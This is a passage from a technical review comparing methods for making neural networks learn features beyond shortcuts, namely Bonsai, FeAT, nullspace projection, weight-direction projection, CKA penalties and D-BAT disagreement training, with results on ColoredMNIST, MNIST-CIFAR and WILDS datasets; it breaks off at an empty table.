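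In Bonsai, a new model has to perform well on the group its predecessor got right. In FeAT, the old head has to perform well on that group, and the new head is trained on it only as part of the full training set. In the ColoredMNIST example, both methods favour a new model that follows shape. Such a model is wrong on 25% of all images and 25% of those where colour fails, and no model based on shape and colour has a lower worst-case error across these two groups.

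Measurements on ColoredMNIST fit this. After round 1 the network had 85.1% training accuracy and 11.1% test accuracy, which is what a colour model would get. After round 2 it had 71.9% and 70.6%, close to what a shape model would get.

For these experiments, Chen and colleagues used a lightweight version of FeAT, which keeps only the sets and the head from the latest round. As they describe it, the new head in round 2 trains only on images where colour indicates the wrong label, so it could classify them all correctly by reversing the colour rule. Such a head would score about 90% on the test set, where colour is usually wrong. The network scored 70.6%, which suggests that it learned shape instead, perhaps because the code keeps the full training set in the maximum. Discarding older sets also lets the network use the first feature again, and in a third round it did return to colour.

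Part of the case for building features before choosing among them is a proof by Chen and colleagues. They analysed a small convolutional network on data with two features, one equally reliable in every training set and one whose reliability varies. Ordinary training learns both at the same time, but learns the one with the stronger average correlation faster. With random starting weights and a strong IRMv1 penalty, which penalises differences between training sets, the network learns neither. If ordinary training has barely begun to learn the stable feature, adding the penalty weakens that feature further. Penalties of this kind select among existing features and rarely create new ones.

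Neither feature in this proof is perfect, so the examples that the stronger one gets wrong continue to supply gradient for the weaker one. Ordinary training therefore learns both features, which is consistent with gradient starvation.

### What the extra rounds cost

Chen and colleagues measured training time and memory use (as a percentage) on Camelyon17 and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model has to label as toxic or not.

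| Method | Camelyon17 time | Camelyon17 memory | CivilComments time | CivilComments memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56 min | 23% | 24.2 h | 36% |
| Bonsai | 215 min | 52% | 58.5 h | 64% |
| FeAT | 101 min | 52% | 28.2 h | 56% |

Bonsai took 3.8 times as long as ordinary training on Camelyon17 and 2.4 times as long on CivilComments. FeAT took 1.8 and 1.2 times as long, respectively. Much of the time FeAT saves comes from skipping the merge, which is a separate training run.

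Memory use grows with the number of groups because each worst-group step needs a batch from every group to find the worst one. Bonsai and the lightweight FeAT need about the same amount of memory with two rounds, but with more rounds Bonsai's groups accumulate, while the lightweight FeAT always holds two. On two other datasets, Chen and colleagues had to reduce Bonsai's batch size to fit it into memory, from 16 to 8 on one and from 72 to 56 on the other.

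### ColoredMNIST: features that still need selecting

Neither method identifies the right feature. Zhang and colleagues use the merged network as the starting point for other training methods that do so by comparing several training sets. In ColoredMNIST, colour is more reliable in one training set than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. IRMv1 and CLOvE favour features for which the same final classifier is best in every training set. vREx penalizes differences in loss between the sets, and IGA and Fishr penalize differences in gradients.

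These methods are hard to train from random starting weights. None of the six that Zhang and colleagues tested with Bonsai exceeded 54% accuracy on a two-class problem. The usual remedy is to begin with some epochs of ordinary training, but the right number is hard to guess, and too many could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The penalties are also too weak to keep a network at a good solution. When Zhang and colleagues started from a network that already relied on shape alone and used the strongest penalties in their search range, training still moved it back towards colour. Shah and colleagues had seen a similar drift in networks that began with slab features.

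One way to avoid this is to freeze the merged features, so that later training can adjust only the final layer. The table shows test accuracy on ColoredMNIST in both papers. "Pretrained" means the method started from an ordinarily trained network and could change all of it. The "Bonsai" and "FeAT" columns use frozen features.

| Final training method | Pretrained (Zhang) | Bonsai (Zhang) | Pretrained (Chen) | Bonsai (Chen) | FeAT (Chen) |
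|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 68.9% | 69.9% | 67.3% | 70.3% | 70.6% |
| vREx | 69.3% | 69.9% | 68.6% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| Fishr | 69.2% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 68.8% | 70.6% |
| IGA | 50.7% | 70.0% | 51.2% | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| CLOvE | 63.7% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary training | 27.3% | 35.6% | 17.1% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| Network that sees only shape | 72.1% | | 72.0% | | |

The two research groups agree on this point about Bonsai. Several methods come within about two points of the shape-only network when they use its frozen features. The difference from ordinary pretraining is small for IRMv1, vREx and Fishr (−0.6 to 3 points), while IGA gains 19 points in both papers.

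The small gains probably understate the benefit in practice. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings, including the number of pretraining epochs, using test accuracy. They point out that this favours ordinary pretraining, whose results depend heavily on the number of epochs. A user without access to the test data would often choose that number badly.

The row for ordinary training shows that Bonsai makes shape available to a classifier but does not make the classifier rely on it. A final layer trained in the ordinary way on the frozen features relies on colour, because colour is still the better predictor in the training data.

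FeAT and Bonsai are hard to rank on this dataset because their results differ by less than two points in most rows, and Bonsai is ahead with IGA. FeAT has a clearer lead on a reversed version of the dataset, where shape is the more reliable cue.

### Camelyon17: two papers, two answers

Camelyon17 is the most important test of these methods on natural data, and the two papers disagree about it. The dataset is part of WILDS, a collection in which training and test data differ in realistic ways. The task is to tell whether a small image of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The training set has 302,436 images from three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 images from another hospital, where equipment and procedures may differ.

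In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary training reached 66.6% at the new hospital. Freezing a two-round Bonsai representation and training only the final layer in the ordinary way reached 78.2%. Adding IRMv1, vREx or CLOvE made almost no difference (77.8% to 78.0%). The second-round model alone scored 73.2%, which suggests that the merged network draws on features from both rounds. Adding a third round to the merge did not improve the result.

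When Chen and colleagues reran the comparison, Bonsai scored 74.0% and ordinary training 74.3%. FeAT scored 77.8%.

These headline numbers aren't quite comparable. Zhang and colleagues tuned their settings in two ways, once on held-out images from the training hospitals, which gave the figures above, and once on images from a fifth hospital. Chen and colleagues selected models on the fifth hospital. The matching figures are:

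| Starting point, then ordinary training | Zhang and colleagues (5 runs) | Chen and colleagues (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 ± 8.7% | 74.3 ± 6.0% |
| Bonsai, all weights trainable | 74.7 ± 4.3% | 74.0 ± 5.3% (see below) |
| Bonsai, frozen | 78.6 ± 2.6% | |
| FeAT | | 77.8 ± 2.5% |

With this tuning, Bonsai beats the baseline by 8.4 points in the first paper but trails it by 0.3 in the second. About half of this drop comes from the baseline, which scores 4.1 points higher in the rerun, and the rest comes from Bonsai, which scores 4.6 points lower.

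The ± figures are standard deviations between runs that differ only in their random seed. Dividing them by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error of each average, which is about 3.9 points for the first paper's baseline and 1.9 for the second's. The 4.1-point difference between the baselines could therefore easily be chance. Bonsai's 8.4-point gain in the first paper is about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not firm. In the rerun, the difference was −0.3 points with a standard error of about 2.5, which is hard to reconcile with a gain as large as 8 under the same conditions.

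The two groups trained Bonsai under different conditions. Chen and colleagues report freezing the features on ColoredMNIST but don't say whether they did so on WILDS. If they let all the weights change, their result is comparable to the 74.7% that Zhang and colleagues got in that setting, and the two agree. Zhang and colleagues trained each round for 10 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and merged for 20 epochs. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 and two rounds of 5,000 steps, with a shorter merge because longer ones overfitted. They gave every method the same number of steps, apart from Bonsai's extra merge. That is fair in terms of compute, but Bonsai starts each network afresh, so each one gets only part of the training steps.

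FeAT's 3.5-point lead over ordinary training has a standard error of about 2 points, so it too may be partly due to chance. The most consistent benefit is that results vary less between runs, as they do for frozen Bonsai in the first paper and FeAT in the second.

Some of Bonsai's gain on Camelyon17 may come from training more than once rather than from blocking features. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare Bonsai with a merge of two ordinary networks trained from different random seeds. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022), a follow-up by two of Bonsai's three inventors, joined the features of separately trained networks without trying to make them differ. The joined features helped far more on changed tasks and data than on the original task.

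### The other WILDS datasets

Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison on five more WILDS datasets, each with its own measure. They include FMoW (satellite images to sort by land use), iWildCam (photographs from animal cameras), Amazon (product reviews), and RxRx1 (images of cells under different genetic treatments). The table gives results for ordinary training from each starting point.

| Dataset and measure | No special start | Bonsai | FeAT |
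|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, accuracy on the worst group | 55.5 ± 1.8 | 63.3 ± 3.5 | 68.1 ± 2.3 |
| FMoW, accuracy on the worst region | 33.6 ± 1.0 | 31.9 ± 0.5 | 33.1 ± 0.8 |
| iWildCam, F1 score averaged over species | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 28.5 ± 0.7 |
| Amazon, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 51.1 ± 0.6 | 48.6 ± 0.6 | 52.9 ± 0.6 |
| RxRx1, average accuracy | 30.2 ± 0.1 | 24.2 ± 0.4 | 30.7 ± 0.4 |

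The gain is large only on CivilComments, at nearly 13 points for FeAT. The groups in this dataset are comments that mention different demographic identities, and they are labeled. When Chen and colleagues used those labels for worst-group training in the last stage, ordinary features reached 69.5%, Bonsai 70.2% and FeAT 71.3%. Training with group labels can therefore achieve most of the gain without the sequential methods, which are most useful when such labels are missing.

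On the remaining datasets, FeAT is within two points of ordinary training, and Bonsai is sometimes clearly worse. Bonsai's 6-point loss on RxRx1 may be partly due to the smaller batches it needed there, but batch size seems unlikely to explain all of its losses, since it also did worse on Amazon, where the batch size was unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe FeAT's improvement as consistent. In this table, that is true relative to Bonsai but not relative to ordinary training, which does slightly better than FeAT on FMoW.

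### Examples that every earlier model gets right

The main limit of reweighting is that it uses information only from mistakes. An example that every earlier model classifies correctly does little to steer the next model towards a new feature, because it belongs only to groups on which an existing feature already works. On MNIST-CIFAR, a perfect first model leaves *B*₁ empty, so Bonsai ends after one round.

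The problem can remain even when the first model makes a few mistakes, if its feature is merely unhelpful on those examples and not misleading. In ColoredMNIST the colour is clear and wrong on every image in *B*₁, so no model can follow it and still do well there. But if 1% of the digits in MNIST-CIFAR were too smudged to read, a second model could use the digit where it is legible and the photograph elsewhere. It would do well on both groups while still depending on the digit for 99% of the images. The few mistakes of a very accurate model may also be mislabelled images, in which case doing well on *B*₁ means memorizing wrong labels.

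In his 2026 thesis, Yunis makes the related objection that methods which give more weight to misclassified examples ignore whatever else the correctly classified ones contain. He lists Bonsai among these methods. The objection holds in substance for Bonsai, although Bonsai does keep the correctly classified examples as a separate group. That group only stops the new model from failing on those examples, and doesn't require it to use different features to get them right.

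The size of an example's loss gives a finer signal than whether the model got it right or wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked a standard image network on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The part of the output that came from the background settled much faster than the part that came from the bird. An accompanying analysis found that the background shifts an example's loss up or down regardless of how strong the bird features are. These results support sorting examples by how well an early model handles them, but this approach still needs some examples in which the shortcut disagrees with the label, and MNIST-CIFAR has none.

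Yunis also tried reweighting with language models, which predict the next word fragment of a text and make many mistakes. He trained models in sequence, giving more weight to the fragments that earlier models had predicted badly. On text from a different source, the resulting ensemble's loss did not differ significantly from that of an ensemble of independently trained models. A variant that gave more weight to confident predictions, which error-based weighting neglects, made no significant difference either.

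## Removing the directions that earlier models used in their weights or representations

Projection prevents the next model from using the directions along which the first model's weights point. It does not rely on the first model's mistakes, so it can be applied even when that model classifies every training example correctly, as networks do on MNIST-CIFAR.

A direction here is a weighted combination of the numbers that a layer receives. A layer that computes only 4*x*₁ + *x*₂ responds to the direction (4, 1), so changing the input affects the layer's output only if this sum changes. Removing that direction from the input makes the sum zero, so the layer gives the same output for every input.

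### Iterative nullspace projection

The method is easiest to follow with linear classifiers, where the block on each one is exact. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to remove a property such as gender from the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent words and texts. Their procedure, *iterative nullspace projection*, has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors *x*.
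2. Remove from every vector its component along the classifier's direction.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

For a two-class classifier with weights *w*, step 2 replaces *x* with

*Px* = *x* − (*w·x* / *w·w*) *w*

Every projected vector satisfies *w·Px* = 0, so the old classifier now gives the same output for all examples. The vectors on which a classifier outputs zero make up its *nullspace*, hence the name. After *n* rounds, the combined projection is

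*P* = *I* − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*w*ᵢᵀ / (*w*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ)

where *I* is the identity matrix. The terms simply add up because each classifier is orthogonal to the earlier ones, as Ravfogel and colleagues proved. The reason is that each training step adds multiples of the training vectors to the weights, and those vectors no longer have any component along the old directions.

Suppose one class centres on (1, 1) and the other on (−1, −1), with independent, normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The best linear classifier gives more weight to the less noisy coordinate. Its direction is *w* = (4, 1), and it is right about 87% of the time. Projection then removes each point's component along *w*. For the point (2, 1), *w·x* is 9 and *w·w* is 17, so the projection subtracts 9/17 of *w* and leaves about (−0.12, 0.47). The class centres move to about (−0.18,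 0.71) and (0.18, −0.71). Because they still differ, a second classifier trained on the projected data can be right about 65% of the time.

Some of the signal survives because the classifier's direction is a compromise between separating the centres and avoiding the noise. Projecting out the direction that joins the centres, (1, 1), would make them coincide, and accuracy would fall to 50% in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this kind of projection on word vectors. One projection removed about as much linearly readable gender information as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less, although the 35 rounds did better on one test of gender associations. A single projection is therefore the better choice for erasing a known property. Iterating is still useful for producing a set of different models, because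 every round yields a new classifier.

### One feature can occupy many directions

Ravfogel and colleagues ran the 35 rounds in their main experiment, which used the 7,500 word vectors with the strongest male association, the 7,500 with the strongest female association and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier separated the two genders with 100% accuracy before the projection and 49.3% after it. They also compared ten directions that the method had learned with ten that people had chosen, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Removing the learned directions cut accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for the chosen ones. They concluded that gender takes up dozens to hundreds of directions in these vectors, many of which people would not think to name.

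In ColoredMNIST, projection can remove colour while preserving shape. At a single pixel, the colour model's direction in the red and green values is (1, −1) and the shape model's is (1, 1). These directions are orthogonal, so projecting out the first leaves the second intact. A red pixel (0.8, 0) and a green pixel (0, 0.8) both become (0.4, 0.4). A mask that ignores signs can't remove the colour while keeping the brightness.

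For a whole image, the first colour model has one weight vector that covers all the pixels. Projecting it out only forces the total of red minus green over the image to zero. A second classifier can still recover the colour from the difference between the middle of the image, where the digit is, and the empty border. Each pixel adds its own colour direction, so blocking colour completely could take very many rounds.

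The block is also exact only for classifiers the method has already trained. After the 35 rounds on word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, although another nonlinear classifier did no better than chance. Ravfogel and colleagues expected some leakage because they designed the method to remove only linear information. If one class forms a ring around the other, no straight line separates the two, but the distance from the centre does. A deep network in the next round can use such nonlinear information.

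*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a neural network and uses its gradient. If *f*(*x*) is the network's log-odds for the property, the method changes each vector to

*x* − (*f*(*x*) / ‖∇*f*(*x*)‖²) ∇*f*(*x*)

For a linear classifier, *f*(*x*) is *w·x* and its gradient is *w*, so this reduces to the nullspace formula. For a neural network, the gradient differs between examples, and this more general formula removes the property only to the extent that *f* is approximately linear near each example. But unlike repeated linear projections, which shrink the vectors towards zero, the method doesn't delete any direction from the dataset as a whole.

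### What else a projection removes

A projection also removes any other information that lies along the deleted direction. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this side effect when they applied their method inside a trained network. They froze the network, projected the representation that feeds its last layer, and retrained that layer. The network classified tweets as happy or sad, and the projection was meant to remove information about whether the author wrote in African American or Standard American English.

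When dialect and sentiment were unrelated in the data, removing dialect barely changed accuracy (from 76% to 75%). When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, removing dialect lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. It also narrowed the gap between the dialect groups in how often the classifier recognized a given sentiment correctly, from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the accuracy loss came from losing the dialect cue, but 67% is well below the 75% that the classifier reached when there was no such cue, so the projection probably removed some of the sentiment signal too.

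Removing the direction an earlier model used can also remove features that later models need, because every feature worth finding predicts the label and is therefore correlated with the features the method blocks. The worst case is a first model that mixes two features, and gradient masks fail in this case too. If two coordinates both equal the label, +1 or −1, and the first classifier's direction is (1, 1), projecting out that direction turns every example into (0, 0).

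### Deleting the first network's directions from the inputs

Morwani and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks with one hidden layer. They defined simplicity bias as a network's output depending almost entirely on a low-dimensional projection of the input. They proved that very wide networks of this kind have this bias when a straight boundary can separate the classes. The network then relies mainly on the one direction that separates them, no matter how many other, more complex features the data contain. They also found that networks trained on real image datasets, including Waterbirds, depend on few directions.

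If the first network uses only a few directions, a researcher can find them in its weights. The *singular value decomposition* writes any weight matrix *W* as a sum, so that the layer's response to an input is

*Wx* = Σᵢ σᵢ (*v*ᵢ·*x*) *u*ᵢ

The singular value decomposition of a layer's weight matrix gives a set of input directions *v*ᵢ, strengths σᵢ and output directions *u*ᵢ. The layer multiplies the input's component along each *v*ᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along *u*ᵢ. The directions with the largest strengths usually contribute most to the output. OrthoP, a method from Morwani and colleagues, removes the top input directions of the first network's first layer from the training inputs and trains a second network on what remains.

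Even a nonlinear second network can't recover the deleted coordinates, because it never receives them. It can still find the same feature in other directions, as the second colour model did above. Morwani and colleagues found that models trained this way are significantly more robust to random noise in the inputs. That suggests the networks together rely on more of the input, but it doesn't identify which features they use. Swapping a known feature would test more directly whether they rely on it.

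### Projecting every layer's weights

Yunis ran this swap test on MNIST-CIFAR with a method that blocks directions throughout the network. Each of his rounds works as follows:

1. Train the network until it converges, which usually took 2,000 passes through the data.
2. Decompose the weight matrix of every layer except the last, and add its top three input directions *v*ᵢ to a list for that layer.
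3. Reset all the weights and the optimizer to fresh starting values.
4. Train again, removing the listed directions from every gradient and from the weights.

If the columns of *Ṽ* are the listed directions for one layer, step 4 replaces the gradient ∇*W* with

∇*W* (*I* − *ṼṼ*ᵀ)

and does the same to *W*. A layer with these weights computes *W*(*I* − *ṼṼ*ᵀ)*x*, which is what it would compute if the directions were missing from its input. The method is therefore nullspace projection at every layer, with directions that come from the weights instead of a separate classifier. Projecting the gradients alone would not be enough. The fresh weights have random components along the listed directions, and Adam, the optimizer Yunis used, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which can tilt an update back towards a blocked direction.

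OrthoP takes the singular directions of the first-layer weights, so Yunis seems to be mistaken in describing it as a naive projection that doesn't use the singular directions. The difference between the two methods is that OrthoP blocks directions only in the input, while Yunis also blocks them in the hidden layers.

He used a fully connected network with four layers and 256 units per hidden layer, and ran up to 50 rounds with five random seeds. By round 50, the list for each hidden layer holds 150 of its 256 possible input directions, so the width of the layers limits the number of rounds. To see what a model relied on, he replaced one half of each test image with the corresponding half of an image from the other class and kept the original label. A model that uses only the digit gets every image wrong when the digit is swapped and is unaffected when the photograph is swapped.

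| Test | Early rounds | Late rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Error after swapping the digit | Nearly 100% | Below 50%, close to the error on unchanged images |
| Error after swapping the photograph | Same as on unchanged images | Above 60% or 70% |
| Accuracy of a linear probe for car or truck | 65.1 ± 0.5% | 69.3 ± 3.9% |

The swap results show that the later models depended heavily on the photograph. None of the remedies tried by Shah and colleagues had achieved this. A model that ignores the digit and is right on 70% of normal images will be wrong on 70% of images with swapped photographs, so the later models' figures are about what a mediocre photograph classifier would produce. GoogLeNet did far better on the same photographs. Yunis's late models had nearly zero training error, so they had probably memorized some of the training photographs.

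In the text, he writes that the error on unchanged test images rises over the rounds, but in a figure caption he writes that it falls. A rise is more plausible, because in both places he attributes the change to the features getting harder, and harder features should reduce accuracy.

The first-layer directions show that the change was gradual. In round 1, the top two were digit detectors with almost no weight on the photograph. In the middle rounds, the network used increasingly fine curves and edges in the digit. It started using the photograph only when fine detail was all that remained of the digit. A person sees the digit as one feature, but the projection had to remove it piece by piece over many rounds. Removing three new directions per round is a compromise, because removing fewer would slow the process and removing more would risk blocking directions that a later model needs.

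The linear probe gives weaker evidence. Yunis joined the middle-layer representations of five models, taken from either early or late rounds, and trained a linear classifier on them to tell cars from trucks. The probe was about four points more accurate on the late models than on the early ones, a gain only slightly larger than the spread of the late result. It reached 65% on the early models even though their predictions ignored the photograph, because a hidden layer can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. Yunis also thinks the absolute numbers are high because the probe was nearly as large as the networks.

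### Why the matrix structure matters

Two variants of the experiment failed. In one, Yunis flattened each weight matrix into a vector and made the new gradients orthogonal to the old vectors. The later models learned almost nothing about the photograph. He suggests that orthogonality is too easy to satisfy in so many dimensions. A 256 by 256 weight matrix has 65,536 dimensions when flattened, and each old vector rules out only one direction.

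A second network can read the same input direction as the first even if its flattened weights must be orthogonal to the first network's. Suppose the first network's layer is the matrix *u*₁*v*ᵀ, which reads the input direction *v* and writes the result to *u*₁. A second network could use *u*₂*v*ᵀ, where *u*₂ is orthogonal to *u*₁. The inner product of the flattened matrices is (*u*₁·*u*₂)(*v·v*) = 0, so the constraint allows the second matrix, although both layers read only *v* from the input. Projecting out *v* itself rules out the second matrix, because no unit in the layer can then read that direction.

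The other variant used Muon, an optimizer that gives relatively more of each update to the weaker singular directions. In principle this should help the networks learn neglected features, but they still didn't use the photograph. Gradient starvation may be the reason, because distributing the gradient more evenly doesn't help when the gradient is close to zero.

### Orthogonal weights that carry the same information

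The projection method didn't carry over to ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. Yunis trained it on small ImageNet images and in each round removed directions that made up 5% of a layer's total singular-value strength. On a transfer test, the resulting models did little better together than independently trained ones. Their internal representations were also about as similar to each other as those of the independent models, so orthogonal weights had not produced different features.

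This can happen in several ways, even when the projection is applied correctly. The simplest is redundancy in a layer's input. If two units always carry the same value, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same output even though they are orthogonal.

Yunis gives an example of two vectors that are orthogonal but nearly duplicates. The vector *a* is a 1 followed by a hundred entries of 0.1, and *b* is a 1 followed by a hundred entries of −0.1, so their inner product is 1 − 100 · 0.01 = 0. Suppose an input's first entry is 5 and its other entries are +1 or −1 at random. The hundred small terms sum to around 1 in size, with opposite signs for the two vectors. If they add 0.8 to the output of *a*, the outputs are 5.8 and 4.2. Both outputs come mostly from the first entry, which the projection was supposed to block.

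A network can also relearn the same features by rearranging its hidden units. Suppose the first network detects two useful patterns with hidden units 1 and 2, and its next layer combines them with the weights (1, 1, 0, 0). The second network can avoid this direction by detecting the same patterns with units 3 and 4 and combining them with (0, 0, 1, 1). The two weight vectors are orthogonal, but the networks compute the same function. Yunis thinks his ResNet models very likely rediscovered the same features this way.

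A network can rearrange its hidden layers but not the pixels it receives. In a fully connected network, the first layer has separate weights for every pixel, so a direction blocked there refers to the same pixels in every round. That may be why the method worked on MNIST-CIFAR. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so blocking a filter direction in its first layer can't single out the half that contains the digit.

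### Penalizing similar representations

Because of these problems, Yunis replaced the projection with a penalty on what the hidden layers output. It uses a measure called *linear CKA* (centred kernel alignment), which compares how two networks arrange the same examples. Let *X* and *Y* hold the outputs of a chosen layer in the two networks for a batch of examples, with one row per example and one column per unit, and with each column shifted so that its average is zero. Then

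CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1. Reordering the units of either network doesn't change it, so a model can't lower it by moving its detectors around. Yunis's thesis prints the numerator as ‖*XY*ᵀ‖². For matrices laid out in this way, that would be an error, since any two one-unit layers would then score 1, whatever they detect. His description of the measure fits the version given here.

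For example, a layer might have one unit that detects colour, with outputs (1, 1, −1, −1) on four images. If the second network's unit outputs (−2, −2, 2, 2), *X*ᵀ*Y* is −8 and the CKA is 64 / (4 · 16) = 1, because the second unit detects the same thing with the sign and scale changed. If its outputs are (1, −1, 1, −1), *X*ᵀ*Y* and the CKA are both 0.

The first model trains normally. For each later model *f*ᵢ and each batch, Yunis draws one earlier model *f*ⱼ at random, runs the batch through both, and minimizes

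*L*(*f*ᵢ) = *L*_task(*f*ᵢ) + γ · (1/*N*) Σₗ CKA(*X*ₗⁱ, *X*ₗʲ)

where *L*_task is the ordinary loss, *N* is the number of layers compared, *X*ₗⁱ is the output of layer *l* in model *i*, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Comparing with every earlier model at each step would take too much memory or disk space, so the random draw stands in for the full comparison. For ResNet-18, Yunis tried values of γ from 0.1 to 1,000 and found that 10 worked best, with the penalty on the second convolution in each of the network's blocks.

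Like the gradient penalty, this is a soft constraint that works even if the earlier models made no mistakes. Unlike the projection, it doesn't require choosing how many directions to remove. The models it produced were more useful together than independently trained ones on images, but not on text.

CKA can fall even when the second network still relies on the same feature, which may explain the text result. In the colour example, suppose the second network keeps the colour unit unchanged and adds a unit with outputs (3, −3, 3, −3), which the next layer ignores. Its CKA with the first network falls from 1 to 0.11 because the added unit varies much more than the colour unit and dominates the comparison, but its predictions can still depend on colour alone.

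Yunis found signs of this in his language models. The penalty made their representations dissimilar, but the gradients of the ordinary loss at the same layers stayed as similar as they were between independent models. In the image models, the gradients changed along with the representations. He suspects that predicting text takes up so much of a network's capacity that little is left for a different solution, so the network satisfies the penalty without changing its predictions much. He therefore turned to comparing the models' outputs directly.

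## Requiring disagreement with earlier models on unlabelled data

Comparing outputs on the training data leaves little room for models to differ, because every accurate model must give the same correct labels there. Yunis rewarded language models for predicting differently from one another, using three measures of difference. On text from another source, the resulting ensembles did no better than ensembles of independently trained models.

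D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) avoids this conflict by using a second set of inputs, which need no labels. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train the first model in the ordinary way. They then train the second to fit the same labelled data while predicting differently from the first on these extra inputs, which come from another distribution, such as images from another hospital.

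### The disagreement loss

Each training step draws a labelled example (*x*, *y*) and an unlabelled input *x̃*, and adjusts model 2 to lower

ℓ(*f*₂(*x*), *y*) + α · *A*(*x̃*)

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. For two classes, 0 and 1, the penalty is

*A*(*x̃*) = −log( *p*₁(0) · *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) · *p*₂(0) )

*p*₁(0) is the probability that model 1 gives to class 0 on the unlabelled input, and the other terms follow the same notation. The sum in the brackets is the chance that the two models' labels would differ if each model drew a label at random from its own probabilities. Suppose model 1 gives class 1 a probability of 0.9. If model 2 does the same, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If model 2 gives class 1 a probability of 0.1, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If model 1 gives each class a probability of 0.5, the sum is 0.5 whatever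 model 2 predicts, so the penalty on that input has no effect on model 2's training.

With more than two classes, D-BAT treats the new model's top class as one class and groups all the others into a second. With several earlier models, it averages the penalty over all of them.

The justification comes from the theory of adapting models to new data. Assume that some unknown function labels both the training data and the new data correctly. It must be one of the functions that fit the training data, so model 1's error on the new data can't exceed its disagreement there with the fitting function that differs from it most. Model 2 approximates the function that differs most. Its disagreement with model 1 therefore estimates how wrong model 1 could be, but nothing in the loss makes model 2 correct.

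### Two features that separate in the unlabelled set

Suppose colour and shape each take the value 0 or 1, and both always equal the class in the labelled data. Model 1 has learned to predict the class from colour. The unlabelled set consists of equal numbers of the two combinations missing from the labelled data. The table shows the probability that each model gives to class 1.

| Colour, shape | Set | Model 1 | Model 2 if it copies colour | Model 2 if it learns shape |
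|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Labelled, class 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0, 0 | Labelled, class 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | Unlabelled | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | Unlabelled | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both versions of model 2 have a loss of 0.01 on the labelled data, so ordinary training does not favour shape. The disagreement penalty is 3.92 for the colour version and 0.02 for the shape version.

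Pagliardini and colleagues proved the general result for this setting when the first model is fully confident. The penalty is smallest only when model 2 puts (1, 0) in class 0 and (0, 1) in class 1. The labelled data determine its answers for the other two inputs, and these four answers together make up the shape rule.

### When disagreement forces a new feature

The proof requires the unlabelled set to contain combinations of features that the training data lack. A model that uses the old feature and a model that uses the new one must give different answers on some of the unlabelled inputs. The new feature must also be easier for the network to learn than the difference between labelled and unlabelled inputs.

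If the unlabelled set contains only (1, 1) and (0, 0), the first requirement fails. The labels then push model 2 to agree with model 1 on the same inputs where the penalty pushes it to disagree. Let *q* be the probability that model 2 gives to the correct class. If model 1 gives that class probability 1, the combined loss is −log *q* − α log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 1/(1 + α). At α = 1, model 2 gives each class probability 0.5. At α = 0.01, it gives about 0.99 to the class that model 1 predicts. Neither value of α encourages model 2 to learn shape.

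A mixed set causes a different problem. If all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, the two features point to the same class on half of the unlabelled images. Both models should agree there, but the penalty still pushes model 2 towards the wrong class. The best value of *q* on these images is now 1/(1 + α/2). At α = 1, model 2 is right with a confidence of two thirds. Above α = 2, it predicts the wrong class even on labelled images, and so predicts the opposite of the colour rule on every image.

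The second requirement fails if the unlabelled images differ from the labelled ones in some unrelated way. Suppose they come from a camera that leaves a faint tint. Model 2 can predict from colour on images without the tint and reverse that prediction on images with it. It would then fit the labels and disagree with model 1 on every unlabelled image without using shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and found that larger networks need a smaller α, because they more easily learn to disagree in this way. Their experiments used values of α from 1 down to 0.000001.

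Generating the unlabelled inputs automatically would remove the need to collect them. Pagliardini and colleagues did this for points in a plane by searching near each training point for the place where the two models disagreed most. They report that this fails for deep networks on images, because tiny, meaningless changes to the pixels can make the models disagree.

### Results on six datasets

Pagliardini and colleagues tested pairs of models on six datasets. In three of them, a shortcut predicts every training label but is random in the test set. One is MNIST-CIFAR, and another replaces its photographs with pictures of coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST. The third has ten classes of digits, each with its own colour, so colour is fully reliable in training, unlike in ColoredMNIST. The three natural datasets were Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object in four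 visual styles.

In one set-up, the unlabelled inputs came from the test distribution. In the other, they came from elsewhere: unused digits, other types of clothing, photographs of frogs, cats and other categories, a different hospital, or a different visual style. Pagliardini and colleagues picked the better of the two models by accuracy on labelled validation data, and the table shows that model's test accuracy.

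| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
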